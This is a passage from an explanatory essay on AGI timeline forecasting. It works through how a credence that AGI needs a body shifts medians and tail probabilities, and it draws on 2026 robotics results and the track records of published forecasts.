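If AGI needs a body, the chance of the proof is now the weighted average of 4 and 40 percent, which is 28 percent. The likelihood ratio is 40/28, or about 1.4, so *p* falls only to 23 percent and the median only to 7.6 years. The proof nearly eliminates the first version of the claim but slightly raises the probability of the second. With these starting numbers, no amount of success in mathematics could lower *p* below 22 percent, because the second version is compatible with any such success.

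However, the necessity claim gets harder to defend each time an AI without a body masters another kind of desk work and the defender replies that a body didn't matter there either. AGI as defined here has to do nearly all cognitive work, not all of it. If people needed bodies only to learn a few jobs, such as planning crane lifts, an AI without a body could be bad at those jobs and still qualify as AGI. The second version of the claim is therefore true only if a large part of desk work depends on a body.

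The AI also did not produce the proof alone. Euronews' headline, *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026), credited AI, while Williams' credited the mathematician. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the work, starting in an easier setting and then moving to another in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He said that Claude made a crucial suggestion at a late stage. A defender of the necessity claim could argue that the guidance came from someone who had grown up with a body. That makes the result less surprising if AGI needs a body, and so lowers the ratio a little more. But a crucial suggestion from Claude would still be hard to explain if advanced mathematical reasoning requires a body.

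The forecaster also shouldn't count every new theorem as separate evidence. The Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes results are in the same field, and Alpöge worked on both. Once the first has shown that AI without a body can help produce mathematics of this quality, the second is likely whether or not AGI needs a body for other work, so its ratio is close to one. Using a ratio of four for each would overstate the evidence and bring *p* down to under 3 percent.

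Tasks that depend on physical intuition would be a better test. Suppose people who disagree about bodies agree in advance that an AI trained only on text and video has a 60 percent chance of matching experienced engineers at planning difficult lifts by 2028 if AGI doesn't need a body, and a 15 percent chance if it does. Success would then have a likelihood ratio of four, and defenders of the necessity claim couldn't say afterwards that a body hardly matters for this kind of work. Failure would be 40 percent likely if AGI doesn't need a body and 85 percent likely if it does, so it would raise *p* from 30 to 48 percent.

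### When AGI might need other things too

A body is one of several things people think AI may be missing. Some think AGI needs continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job. Others, including Fjelland, think it needs something like a social upbringing. If a forecaster gives each of these three claims a 30 percent chance, the chance that at least one is true depends on how much they overlap.

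If the three claims are all true or all false together, the chance that at least one is true is still 30 percent. If they are independent, it rises to 66 percent, because the chance that none is true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34 percent. It could reach 90 percent only if no two could be true together, which is hard to believe when the reasons for them are so similar.

The truth is probably between full overlap and independence. Perhaps there is a 20 percent chance that an artificial mind has to develop much as a child does, in which case it needs all three. If it doesn't have to develop that way, each might still be necessary for its own reasons, with a 12.5 percent chance that is independent of the others. Each claim then has an overall probability of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125, which is again 30 percent.

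| How the three claims are related | At least one is true | Another is true if AGI doesn't need a body |
|---|---|---|
| Full overlap | 30% | 0% |
| Partial overlap, as above | 46% | 23% |
| Independence | 66% | 51% |

Only the last column matters for the mixture. A forecaster who thinks the claims are independent should expect AGI to need continual learning or a social upbringing in about half of the futures where it doesn't need a body, so the not-needed forecast has to include the extra time. If the claims overlap fully, it needs no such adjustment. Replacing *p* with 66 percent would be wrong in any case, because it would apply the wait for a body to futures in which AGI needs only better software for learning.

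Overlap also means that evidence about one claim is evidence about the others. In the example of partial overlap, suppose AGI turns out not to need a social upbringing. That rules out the possibility that it must develop like a child, and the chance that it needs a body falls from 30 to 12.5 percent. If the claims were independent, that chance would stay at 30 percent.

The philosopher David Chalmers made a calculation of this kind in a 2022 lecture, later published as an article. His subject was whether large language models could be conscious, which is a different question from whether an AI can do cognitive work. He listed six things that consciousness might require and that typical language models of the time seemed to lack:

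- biology
- senses and a body
- models of the world and of oneself
- recurrent processing, meaning feedback loops between outputs and inputs
- a global workspace, through which the parts of a mind share information
- unified agency, meaning stable goals and beliefs

On mainstream assumptions, Chalmers thought it reasonable to give each of six proposed requirements for consciousness at least a one-in-three chance of being necessary. If the six were independent, the chance that none is necessary would be at most (2/3)⁶, or about 9 percent, so a system that lacked all six would have no more than that chance of being conscious. Chalmers noted that they aren't independent, which raises the figure, and that there may be other requirements he hadn't considered, which lowers it. He settled on a figure under 10 percent and warned against taking the numbers too seriously.

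That warning is justified, because the answer is very sensitive to overlap among the requirements. If all six were real or unreal together, the chance that none is real would be 67 percent instead of 9. Chalmers also faced the same difficulty with polls as a forecaster estimating *p*. For some requirements he could consult a survey of which theories consciousness researchers accepted or found promising, but he noted that turning such answers into credences takes further work. His surveys contained less information about the need for senses.

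His one-in-three figures describe mainstream opinion, and he would have put several of them lower himself. He was somewhat sceptical that consciousness or understanding requires senses and a body. He argued that a thinker with neither could still reason about mathematics and its own existence. He also thought that virtual bodies could support a mind as well as physical ones.

These six doubts nearly ruled out consciousness in the language models of 2022, but Chalmers was much less pessimistic about future systems because he considered all of the gaps except perhaps biology to be temporary. He thought it reasonable to give more than a 50 percent chance that sophisticated systems with senses, bodies and the other non-biological features would exist within a decade, and at least a 50 percent chance that such systems would be conscious. Together these give a chance of 25 percent or more that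 conscious systems would exist within a decade.

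## How long would the wait be if a body were needed?

The credence *p* determines how much weight a forecast gives to the case where AGI needs a body, but not how late AGI would arrive in that case. The median waits in the worked example, 18 years if AGI needs a body and 6 years if it doesn't, were assumptions. The gap between Metaculus's two questions doesn't measure the delay from needing a body either, so a forecaster has to estimate the parts of that delay and combine them.

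### The later of two dates

If AGI needs a body, developers have to finish two projects. One is the mind, meaning everything else that AGI requires, such as better algorithms and enough computing power. The other is an adequate body. Once they have both, the system may still have to spend time learning through the body:

AGI date = later of (mind date, body date) + learning time

The mind date is when AGI would have arrived if it didn't need a body. Subtracting it gives the conditional delay:

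delay = max(0, body date − mind date) + learning time

Suppose developers finish the mind in 2033 and the body in 2040, and the system then learns for two years. AGI arrives in 2042, nine years after the mind was ready. If the mind isn't ready until 2039, AGI still arrives in 2042, but the delay is only three years. If the mind is ready in 2033, but the body is ready in 2030 and developers can collect the necessary experience by 2033, there is no delay.

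Both dates are uncertain, so the forecast also depends on how they are related. Suppose the mind and the body each have a median wait of 10 years. The chance that both are ready within 10 years is 25 percent if the two waits are independent, and 50 percent if the mind and body are always ready at the same time.

Most plausible cases lie in between. If the logarithms of the two waits follow a joint bell curve with correlation *r*, the chance that both waits are shorter than their medians is 1/4 + arcsin(*r*)/(2π). The table also gives the median time until both waits are over, using the same spread as the worked example.

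| Correlation between the two waits | Both ready within 10 years | Median wait for both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 25% | 17 years |
| 0.5 | 33% | 15 years |
| 0.8 | 40% | 13 years |
| 1 (always together) | 50% | 10 years |

Anyone who concludes that AGI will take ten years because the mind and the body will each take ten years is assuming the last row. Even in the first three rows, the body is ready first in half of the futures, so the median delay, leaving learning time aside, is zero, though the average delay is above zero.

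In the worked example, the mind has a median wait of 6 years. For AGI to have a median wait of 18 years, the body's median wait must be just under 15 years if the two dates are independent. The body would then be ready before the mind in about a quarter of futures. If the two dates always move together, the body's median wait must be 18 years, and the body takes three times as long as the mind in every future.

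### Why the dates should move together

The main reason to expect a high correlation is that developers now build robot software out of general AI. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model from the company Physical Intelligence. The model has about 5 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, and 4 billion of them started out in Gemma 3, a Google model that handles images and text. A separate image generator, also adapted from an existing model, draws what the scene should look like a few seconds later. As general models improve, robot developers can build on the improved versions.

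Automated researchers would strengthen the connection by speeding up both projects. A chip shortage, a war or a collapse in investment would delay both.

Hardware has less in common with the mind. *Robotics and Embodied Intelligence*, from GESDA, a Geneva foundation that surveys scientists about future research, puts major breakthroughs in robot hardware about 15 years away. Robots need better touch sensors, batteries and efficient chips, and better language models don't directly provide them. The two projects also compete for researchers and computing power, so faster progress on one could delay the other. A correlation between 0.5 and 0.8 for their arrival times seems reasonable, or higher if a simulated body is enough, because both projects would then be software.

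### What robots could do by late 2026

In May 2025, Wang and Sun's *Toward Embodied AGI* proposed five levels for general-purpose robots and placed the field between levels 1 and 2. A level 1 robot reliably does a single task, and a level 2 robot can break an instruction into a series of familiar actions. Level 3 requires a wide range of different tasks, a full set of senses and quick reactions. Wang and Sun thought the best models of the time could cope much better with new places than with new tasks.

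Robots have since improved at new tasks. Ai and colleagues tested their model in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were new to it, with sequences of three to six instructions. It followed most of them and did much better than its predecessors. It could also do some short jobs for which nobody had deliberately collected data, such as scooping rice into a cooker or wiping a pair of headphones. Its success rate was often above 90 percent on familiar tasks, and between 60 and 80 percent on unfamiliar tasks or familiar tasks with an unfamiliar robot.

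One of their experiments compared the model with people at folding shirts using a pair of large industrial arms. The researchers had collected their shirt-folding data on much smaller, lighter robots. Ten expert human operators, who averaged 375 hours of experience controlling robots remotely, tried the task with the large arms for the first time. They succeeded in 80.6 percent of attempts and the model in 80 percent. The model also changed its grip to suit the larger arms instead of copying the one in its training data.

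Longer jobs remain difficult. Telling the robot to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer didn't work, because the job takes several stages and up to five minutes. A person had to coach it through each step. The researchers then used the coaching to train a second model to give the instructions, and the robot did about as well without the person. They also admit that with so much training data, it is hard to be sure which tasks are new to the robot.

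The robots had two-fingered grippers, and the model received camera images and joint positions but no touch data. The robots still folded laundry, peeled vegetables and made espresso. Robots can evidently do more without touch sensors than Brooks's essay might lead a reader to expect, although none of these tasks is as delicate as lighting a match.

Factory results are good but harder to interpret. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduces Google DeepMind's most capable robot-control model so far. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), DeepMind tried the model on more than 200 tasks and found success rates 30 to 100 percent higher than an earlier baseline. In a trial at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid picked metal brackets out of bins and sorted them in the order the production line needed. It succeeded 96 percent of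 the time, but one failure in 25 would be a nuisance on a production line. DeepMind also didn't disclose how many attempts the robot made or how long they took.

Changes that a person would hardly notice can make a robot perform worse. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports that general-purpose robot models are usually more sensitive to a moved camera, or to where the robot and objects start, than to different lighting or backgrounds.

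Robot training data has grown quickly. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) uses more than 100,000 hours of recorded real-world movement, about as many hours as a 17-year-old has been awake. According to 华尔街见闻's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*, the company Generalist passed 500,000 hours with its GEN-1 model in April 2026, which is more than 85 years of waking life. GEN-1 averaged a 99 percent success rate on several simple tasks, up from 64 percent for the previous model.

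Generalist's next model, GEN-1.5, can attempt a new task after seeing one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, without further training. Researchers taught a robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with a banana, and the robot swept with that. A few seconds can't teach a robot to grasp things, and Generalist compares the demonstration to a reminder of something the model can almost do already.

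Models are also getting bigger. *ScaleVLA* (2026) extends the approach to 552 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as π0.7 has. Size may help with planning, but a robot also has to react in time, and Wang and Sun noted in 2025 that this requirement kept leading robot models below 5 billion parameters.

For most household and factory work, 60 to 80 percent success on new tasks is far too low. A robot that completes each step of a five-step chore 80 percent of the time will finish the chore only about a third of the time, unless it can recover from mistakes. But a body for learning doesn't have to be reliable. Children learn even though they often drop things, and Ai and colleagues deliberately trained their model on failed attempts as well as successful ones. A forecaster who thinks AGI must learn with a body, but not necessarily one as capable as a person's, could reasonably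 conclude that an adequate body already exists.

### Would a simulated body shorten the wait?

The definition of embodiment used here includes simulated bodies, so the wait depends on whether a mind could learn what it needs from one. If it could, the body date may already have passed, and the learning can go much faster. Suppose a system needs 20 years of experience in which each attempt builds on the last. Physical robots would take 20 years to provide it, no matter how many were used, while a simulation running 50 times faster than real time would take less than five months.

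According to GESDA, accurate simulators are becoming easier to get, and researchers have got much better at transferring skills from virtual robots to real ones. AI systems that generate realistic three-dimensional surroundings could also help. But soft and delicate objects remain hard to simulate, and designing virtual worlds is complicated and expensive. GESDA expects data to remain a bottleneck for about five years and doesn't think simulation alone will solve the problem.

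Brooks is more dismissive, and in his January 2026 scorecard he ridicules plans to learn a model of the world from video games. A game already contains a model of shapes and a small physics engine, so he thinks developers might as well read its source code. This is a good objection to using simulators to discover physics, because a system can't learn a law that the programmers left out. It is a weaker objection to using them for practice, since pilots train in flight simulators even though engineers already know the equations inside.

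The wait for AGI depends on which parts of physical experience its cognitive work requires. An engineer planning how to lift a girder needs a feel for weight, balance and swing. A simulator can represent a stiff girder on a cable much more easily than a wet towel. If AGI lacks only this kind of physical intuition, simulation may be good enough long before a robot can dress a patient. But if people think abstractly by drawing on the whole of bodily experience, as Mitchell suggests, knowing what the simulation should include may be much harder.

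A system could also do most of its learning in simulation and then use real robots to correct its mistakes. The delay would depend on how much real experience the corrections took.

### How long learning takes

Developers can speed up learning with physical robots by using many at once. GPT-3's training text amounted to 100 lifetimes of reading. If an AI needed 100 lifetimes of waking physical experience, each 80 years long, that would be about 47 million hours. A fleet of 10,000 robots working 16 hours a day would collect it in roughly ten months.

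This calculation fails when experiences have to come one after another, as they often do in the senior jobs for which Ord estimated a wait of six months to 20 years. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord suggests that a chief executive may need a decade or more to see a business cycle and watch competitors make bad bets. Past records wouldn't cover some of the conditions, partly because AI itself would be changing the economy. Simulations, new workplace data and more efficient learning could shorten the wait.

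Most of what people learn by handling things gives feedback within seconds, as when a dropped cup breaks, whereas a chief executive may wait years to see the consequences of a decision. This suggests that the time needed to learn through a body should usually be near the short end of Ord's range, although the range isn't an estimate of that time. Growing plants, caring for patients and maintaining buildings are exceptions.

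The forecast of the mind date should already include the wait for job experience. If the system can gain job experience and physical experience at the same time, only the longer of the two matters. A system that needs five years of job experience and two years with a robot would be ready after five years, not seven.

Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, though he uses the term for AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and would at least double the pace of science. He doesn't assume that AI needs a body. On his forecast, robot developers would have about 11 years from January 2027, nearly twice as long as in the worked example.

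### The record of robot forecasts

Forecasts about robots have often been much too early. Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions that executives made about self-driving cars around 2017. He finds that none of the 18 due by the end of 2025 had come true. Many readers found his own January 2018 forecasts gloomy at the time, but he considers them slightly too optimistic overall.

Several of his dates concern the sort of body that AGI might need:

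| | Brooks's forecast in 2018 | His view in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands, generally available | No earlier than 2030, and he hoped by 2040 | Very slow progress, except with suction grippers |
| An expensive robot that can get around almost any US home | No earlier than 2030 | In danger, because nobody has shown one in a laboratory |
| An affordable one | No earlier than 2035 | Also in danger |
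| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | No earlier than 2028 | Certain not to arrive before 2028, and probably much later |

He has also predicted that robots in use in 2036 will still have "pathetic" dexterity compared with human hands, though he says it may improve a great deal.

This is a good record, but a "no earlier than" forecast is easy to get right, because it is still correct if the robot never arrives.

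His clearest miss, though, was too pessimistic. He expected no driverless taxi service that let riders choose their pick-up and drop-off points in a major US city before 2032. By January 2025 he judged that Waymo, Google's driverless taxi company, had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like one. He doesn't fully count it, because remote staff still give the cars instructions when they get stuck. That is a fair objection to calling the service driverless, but anyone who had used 2032 as the earliest date for useful driverless taxis would have been surprised.

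Waymo's recent record suggests that a machine can be safer than people on average and still make mistakes that no sensible driver would. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Waymo was also giving more than half a million rides a week. But Brooks notes that it withdrew its cars from freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents. In November, after several cars had driven into a construction closure, California barred them from freeways again and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide.

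Driverless cars also show that the length of the wait depends on where you start and stop counting. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), Brooks estimated that a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Products then take longer still to spread, especially if they involve hardware. He first saw a talk about a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich in 1987, and the idea began to seem practical only after a US government race in 2007. By 2026 Waymo had permission to run about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco.

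That makes nearly 40 years from demonstration to a sizeable service, but most of those years went into making the cars safe and practical for public use. A robot that stays in a laboratory doesn't need that work, so the 10 to 20 years is a better guide to the body date than the 40. It is unclear how much of that time has passed. Brooks writes that once a technology works solidly in the laboratory, major improvements often follow about every six months. Robot models have been improving at about that pace, which may mean the slow part is over, though Brooks thinks the companies are collecting the wrong data.

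### The record of AI forecasts

By contrast, forecasts of AI progress on digital tasks have mostly been too low. Todd checked 18 months of these forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 percent by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but by Todd's count the companies reached $100 billion in July.

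Executives got all 18 of their self-driving predictions wrong, but AI company leaders were only a little early about AI. That difference is too large to ignore, even though eighteen months is a short and unusually fast period and robot forecasts cover decades.

Which forecasting record applies depends on the kind of body needed. Simulators and control models are software, which developers can copy and test cheaply, so forecasts may underestimate progress on them, as they did with FrontierMath. Hands, touch sensors and batteries have to work in the physical world, where earlier forecasts overestimated progress, as they did with driverless cars. Erdil, who expects skilled manual work to resist automation for reasons related to Moravec's paradox, would also expect this difference.

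### A short, a middle and a long delay

A forecaster can express these possibilities as three distributions. Each row below gives the chances of four possible delays if AGI needs a body. The probabilities are invented, like those in the worked example.

| | Assumptions | No delay | 3 years | 10 years | 30 years | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | A simulated body or a present-day robot is enough, and feedback is fast | 60% | 30% | 9% | 1% | 2 years |
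| Middle | AGI needs physical robots better than today's, but not humanlike hands | 15% | 20% | 40% | 25% | 12 years |
| Long | AGI needs humanlike touch and dexterity, and these come slowly | 5% | 5% | 30% | 60% | 21 years |

The long distribution is more pessimistic than it may look. If the mind is ready after 6 years, a 30-year delay means the system doesn't finish learning until the end of 2062. If hardware breakthroughs take GESDA's 15 years, the wait after the mind is ready would be only 9 years, plus learning time. If dexterous hands arrive in 2040, as Brooks hopes, the wait would be about 8 years. Citing GESDA or Brooks therefore isn't enough to justify a 30-year delay, and a forecaster has to explain why a suitable body would take another two decades.

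The next table combines each distribution with a 30 percent credence that AGI needs a body and the worked example's 6-year median if it doesn't need one. It assumes that the delay is unrelated to the mind date. This makes the forecasts slightly too late if the mind takes a long time, because robots would improve in the meantime.

| | AGI by 2035, if it needs a body | AGI by 2030, overall | By 2035 | By 2050 | Median | 90th percentile |
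|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 54% | 30% | 62% | 91% | 6.6 years | 22.7 years |
| Middle | 20% | 26% | 52% | 83% | 8.4 | 33.3 |
| Long | 6% | 25% | 48% | 74% | 9.8 | 37.9 |

If AGI needs a body, its chance of arriving by 2035 ranges from 54 to 6 percent, depending on the distribution. The overall chance ranges only from 62 to 48 percent, because the delay applies to just 30 percent of the forecast. The middle distribution gives nearly the same results as the 18-year median wait used so far. Someone with no opinion about the three could weight them equally, which gives an overall chance of 54 percent by 2035 and a median of 8 years.

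Robot demonstrations can help distinguish the three possibilities, but only indirectly. The long distribution becomes less likely if success on unfamiliar tasks keeps rising as developers add data, and more likely if success stalls at around 80 percent until robots have good touch sensors. Neither result would show what an AI needs for cognitive work.

A more direct test would be to train several copies of one AI with different kinds of experience and compare them at desk work that draws on physical intuition, such as planning difficult lifts. One copy would practise in simulation, another with ordinary robots, and a third with robots that have sensitive hands. If the simulated practice helped as much as the robots did, that would be evidence for a short delay. If only the copy with sensitive hands improved, that would be evidence for a long one.

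Suppose the forecaster thinks simulated practice has a 60 percent chance of working as well as practice with robots if the short distribution is right, a 20 percent chance if the middle one is, and a 10 percent chance if the long one is. If the three distributions start with equal weights, finding that simulated practice does work as well would raise the short distribution's weight to 67 percent and the overall chance of AGI by 2035 from 54 to 58 percent. Finding that it doesn't would lower the weight to 19 percent and the chance to 52 percent. If none of the copies did better than an AI with no such practice, and that AI was already good at planning lifts, the forecaster should lower *p* instead of changing the weights.

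## How much probability belongs on very late dates?

In the worked example, a 30 percent credence that AGI needs a body has only a moderate effect on the forecast for the next few years, but it accounts for most of the probability on dates late in the century. About 6 percent of the mixture's probability lies after the end of 2075, and 79 percent of that comes from the case in which AGI needs a body.

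### Why a modest credence can dominate the tail

The end of 2075 is 49 years away. The chance that AGI still hasn't arrived by then is 15.8 percent if it needs a body and 1.8 percent if it doesn't. With a 30 percent credence that it needs one, the two cases contribute 4.75 and 1.25 percentage points to the probability that AGI arrives after 2075. The needed case contributes nearly four times as much despite its lower weight, because such a late date is almost nine times as likely in that case. Even with a credence of only 10 percent, the needed case would account for about half of the probability after 2075.

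| End of | Chance that AGI has not arrived | Share of that chance from the needed case |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 74% | 38% |
| 2035 | 47% | 49% |
| 2040 | 32% | 56% |
| 2050 | 17% | 67% |
| 2075 | 6% | 79% |
| 2100 | 3% | 85% |

The share keeps rising because the example gives both cases the same spread, a log standard deviation of 1. If a body instead takes a long but fairly predictable time, with the same 18-year median and half the spread, the needed case's share reaches about 60 percent in the 2040s, then falls to 35 percent after 2075 and 14 percent after 2100. Under that assumption, something other than a body caused the delay in most of the futures without AGI in 2100.

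Widening the distribution for the case where AGI doesn't need a body has a similar effect. If that distribution has a log standard deviation of 1.5, the case where AGI does need a body accounts for 46 percent of the probability after 2075 instead of 79 percent. For very late dates, a forecaster's uncertainty about the wait in each case matters at least as much as the median wait.

Good news about AI may only slightly reduce the probability of very late dates. Todd found that what AI company leaders predicted would happen in six months typically took six to 18 months. Suppose this leads a forecaster to halve the median wait for AGI if it doesn't need a body, from 6 years to 3, but not to change the wait for a body. The chance that AGI arrives after 2075 falls only from 6.0 to 4.9 percent, and 96 percent of that remaining chance comes from the case where AGI needs a body.

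### If AGI might never arrive

A forecaster who takes Fjelland seriously might think that, if AGI needs a body, there is a 20 percent chance that nobody ever builds AGI. With a 30 percent chance that AGI needs a body, the overall chance that nobody ever builds it is 0.3 × 20, or 6 percent.

The mean date is then undefined, as in the bridge example, but percentiles below the 94th are still defined. The median rises only from 8.2 to 8.5 years, while the 90th percentile moves from 2062 to 2082, and there is no 95th percentile.

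Averaging only the futures in which AGI arrives can make a forecast look more optimistic when it has become more pessimistic. Here that average is 14.9 years, lower than the original mean of 15.8, because some of the slowest futures have dropped out of the calculation. It is better to give the chance that AGI ever arrives, and then percentiles that count the futures where it doesn't.

AGI might also never arrive for reasons unrelated to bodies, such as a catastrophe that ends technological civilisation. The last row of this table gives both cases a 10 percent chance that AGI never arrives.

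| Assumption | AGI after 2075 or never | Share from the needed case |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 6% | 79% |
| Needed case has half the spread | 2% | 35% |
| 20% chance of never if AGI needs a body | 11% | 89% |
| 10% chance of never in either case | 15% | 47% |

The last forecast puts the most probability on very late dates, but less than half of that probability comes from the need for a body. We therefore can't infer from a high probability on late dates alone that a forecaster takes seriously the claim that AGI needs a body.

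### How fat published tails are

Published forecasts usually have fatter tails than the worked example, though their targets differ.

| Forecast | Target | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2027 | 2030 | After 2050 |
| Ord, 2026 | AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, and is doubling the pace of science and technology | About 2029 | 2038 | About 2126 |
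| Samotsvety, January 2023 | AI that passes a demanding Turing test | 2026 | 2041 | 2164, leaving out two forecasters |
| Worked example | AGI as defined here | About 2029 | 2035 | 2062 |

Kokotajlo's distribution, which Ord reproduces in the Forethought essay, peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27 percent chance of AGI arriving by then. Ord divides the distribution by US presidential term: 28 percent in the current one, 35 percent in the next, 13 percent in the one after that, and 24 percent later.

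Ord's 80 percent interval runs from 3 to 100 years. His median wait is about four times his 10th percentile, and his 90th percentile is about eight times his median. In a single lognormal these ratios would be equal, so his tail is fat even compared with the curves in the worked example. A mixture of fast and slow cases could produce this shape, but so could many other beliefs.

The early part of Kokotajlo's forecast is already out of date. By April, his median for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*), and in August it reached November 2027. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Even under Kokotajlo's August model, the most aggressive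 of the group's, so large an acceleration by November had less than a 4 percent chance.

That forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, though the same post calls for one. A slowdown could put a good deal of probability on late dates, whether or not AGI needs a body.

The forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) asked eight of its members when an AI would pass an adversarial Turing test against people in the top 5 percent for general knowledge who could also consult experts. On average, they gave a 31 percent chance by 2030, 63 percent by 2050 and 81 percent by 2100. Their median dates ranged from 2034 to 2060. 80,000 Hours still used these January 2023 figures in its 2026 review.

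Two of the eight respondents gave no year for a 90 percent chance of AGI, because each put the chance of it ever arriving at only 80 to 90 percent. The published average of 2164 covers only the six who named a year. If the two missing answers count as later than any date, the median of all eight falls between 2200 and 2250. Leaving out the two most pessimistic answers therefore made the group's 90 percent date look several decades earlier.

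Samotsvety left 19 percent for dates after 2100 or never, close to the 20 percent from the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert in 2026. Neither forecast's target required physical work. The worked example leaves only 3 percent. Raising that to 19 percent through the need for a body alone would require a 60 percent chance that AGI never arrives if it needs a body. The 3 percent is probably too low because the example leaves out catastrophes and permanent bans, but the extra probability should be added whether or not AGI needs a body.

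### How much of these tails is about bodies?

Neither Ord nor Kokotajlo says how much of the probability he puts on very late dates comes from the possibility that AGI needs a body, or from any other missing ingredient. Samotsvety's footnotes come closest to a breakdown. Two forecasters gave no year by which they thought AGI was 90 percent likely, and both cited possible catastrophes as the reason. One of them put 22 percent on AGI arriving after 2100 or never, with 10 to 20 percentage points of that on never. So between about half and nine tenths of this forecaster's late probability reflected the risk of disaster rather than uncertainty about what minds need.

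The other members had different reasons for doubt. Some gave substantial weight to general rules such as Laplace's law, which estimates the chance of a first success from how long people have tried without one. Such a rule leaves substantial probability on very late dates even if no one can identify a specific obstacle.

In July 2026, Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, gave four reasons why AGI might still be a long way off:

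- Automating AI research might take a much wider range of skills than coding.
- Today's models might lack crucial abilities, such as learning from few examples or having original insights.
- Training on tasks with checkable answers might not help much with messier work.
- Automated research might not go much faster without more computing power.

The list doesn't mention a body or give any percentages. Its closest item is the possibility that AI is missing some abilities. Wiblin suggests that original insight may require an internal model of the world that language models aren't fully developing. Someone who thinks only a body can supply that model could count part of this doubt toward the claim that AGI needs a body, while someone who thinks better software could supply it would count the same doubt toward the case where AGI doesn't need one.

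The August forecasts for the Automated Coder are a useful comparison, because few people think that writing software requires a body. Lifland and colleagues gave these dates:

| | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for coding are about two years apart, but their 90th percentiles are 40 years apart. Lifland's 90th percentile is later than the example mixture's 2062, and his stated reasons for caution include flaws in the model and a shortage of training data. If such doubts can produce a tail this fat for coding, they can also do so for AGI, so nobody can infer *p* from a published 90th percentile.

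A survey could ask each forecaster for their 90th percentile date twice, the second time on the assumption that AGI doesn't need a body. The difference would show how much the possibility that AGI needs a body delays that date. In the worked example, the answers would be 2062 and 2048.

### What waiting does to the credence

The shares in the first table of this section also show how *p* should change if AGI fails to appear. The needed case accounts for 49 percent of the probability after 2035, so a forecaster who reaches the end of 2035 without AGI, and has learned nothing else, should raise *p* from 30 to 49 percent. The increase is this large because the chance of getting that far without AGI is 75.6 percent if AGI needs a body and only 34.3 percent if it doesn't.

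This follows from probabilities that the forecaster fixed in advance, so it isn't special pleading (making an excuse for a failed prediction), although it can look like it. In the bridge example, the planner started with a 30 percent credence that the town needed a permit. The planner also gave a 70 percent chance that the bridge would still be closed at the end of 2029 if the town needed a permit, and a 10 percent chance if it didn't. If 2029 ends and the bridge is still closed, the credence that the town needs a permit should rise to 75 percent.

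The same rule lowers *p* if AGI arrives early. A forecaster who learned that AGI had arrived by the end of 2035, but not whether it had a body, should lower *p* to 14 percent. The worked example gives this outcome a 53 percent chance. Weighted by the chances of the two outcomes, 14 and 49 percent average to 30 percent, the starting value of *p*. A forecaster who expects *p* to rise whatever happens should already have a higher *p*.

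It would be special pleading to give no weight to the claim that AGI needs a body until a predicted date had passed, and then use the claim to explain why the prediction failed. It would also be special pleading to count slow progress as evidence for the claim but dismiss fast progress as irrelevant.

The cause of a delay also matters. If governments banned all work towards AGI until 2036, the lack of AGI by then would be equally likely in both cases, and *p* should stay at 30 percent. A chip shortage that slowed progress in both cases would weaken the evidence, as a builders' strike would for the planner.

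A long wait can also mean that the forecast assuming no body is needed was too optimistic. Suppose a forecaster initially gives equal odds to median waits of 6 and 12 years if AGI doesn't need a body. By the end of 2035, *p* rises to only 40 percent, because a 12-year median would account for much of the delay.

A long enough wait for AGI can also count against the necessity claim. If the wait for a body has half the usual spread, *p* rises to about 60 percent in the 2040s and then falls, because by 2100 a suitable body should have existed for decades.

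The forecast wait for AGI can grow as years pass without it. In the worked example, the median wait is 8.2 years at the start of 2027. After nine years without AGI, the median remaining wait is 9.8 years, because the early arrival dates have been ruled out. The AI Futures Project made a similar point about its coding forecast in reply to a reader. It expected another year of data to reduce its uncertainty on average, but if progress looked slow, its uncertainty might spread over more of the later years. Growth in computing power and staff would also be slower in those years.

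Wiblin gives a reason to expect that slowdown around 2030. AI companies have expanded faster than chip production by taking chips that would otherwise go to phones and gaming. By 2030 they will be using so much of the world's output that this can't continue for long. A forecaster should include the slowdown in both cases. Otherwise *p* will rise too much if AGI fails to arrive in the early 2030s.

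### Why a fat tail leaves most of the early risk

If we assign a 30 percent chance to AGI needing a body, the probability that it arrives after 2075 more than triples, but the probability that it arrives by 2030 falls by only about a quarter.

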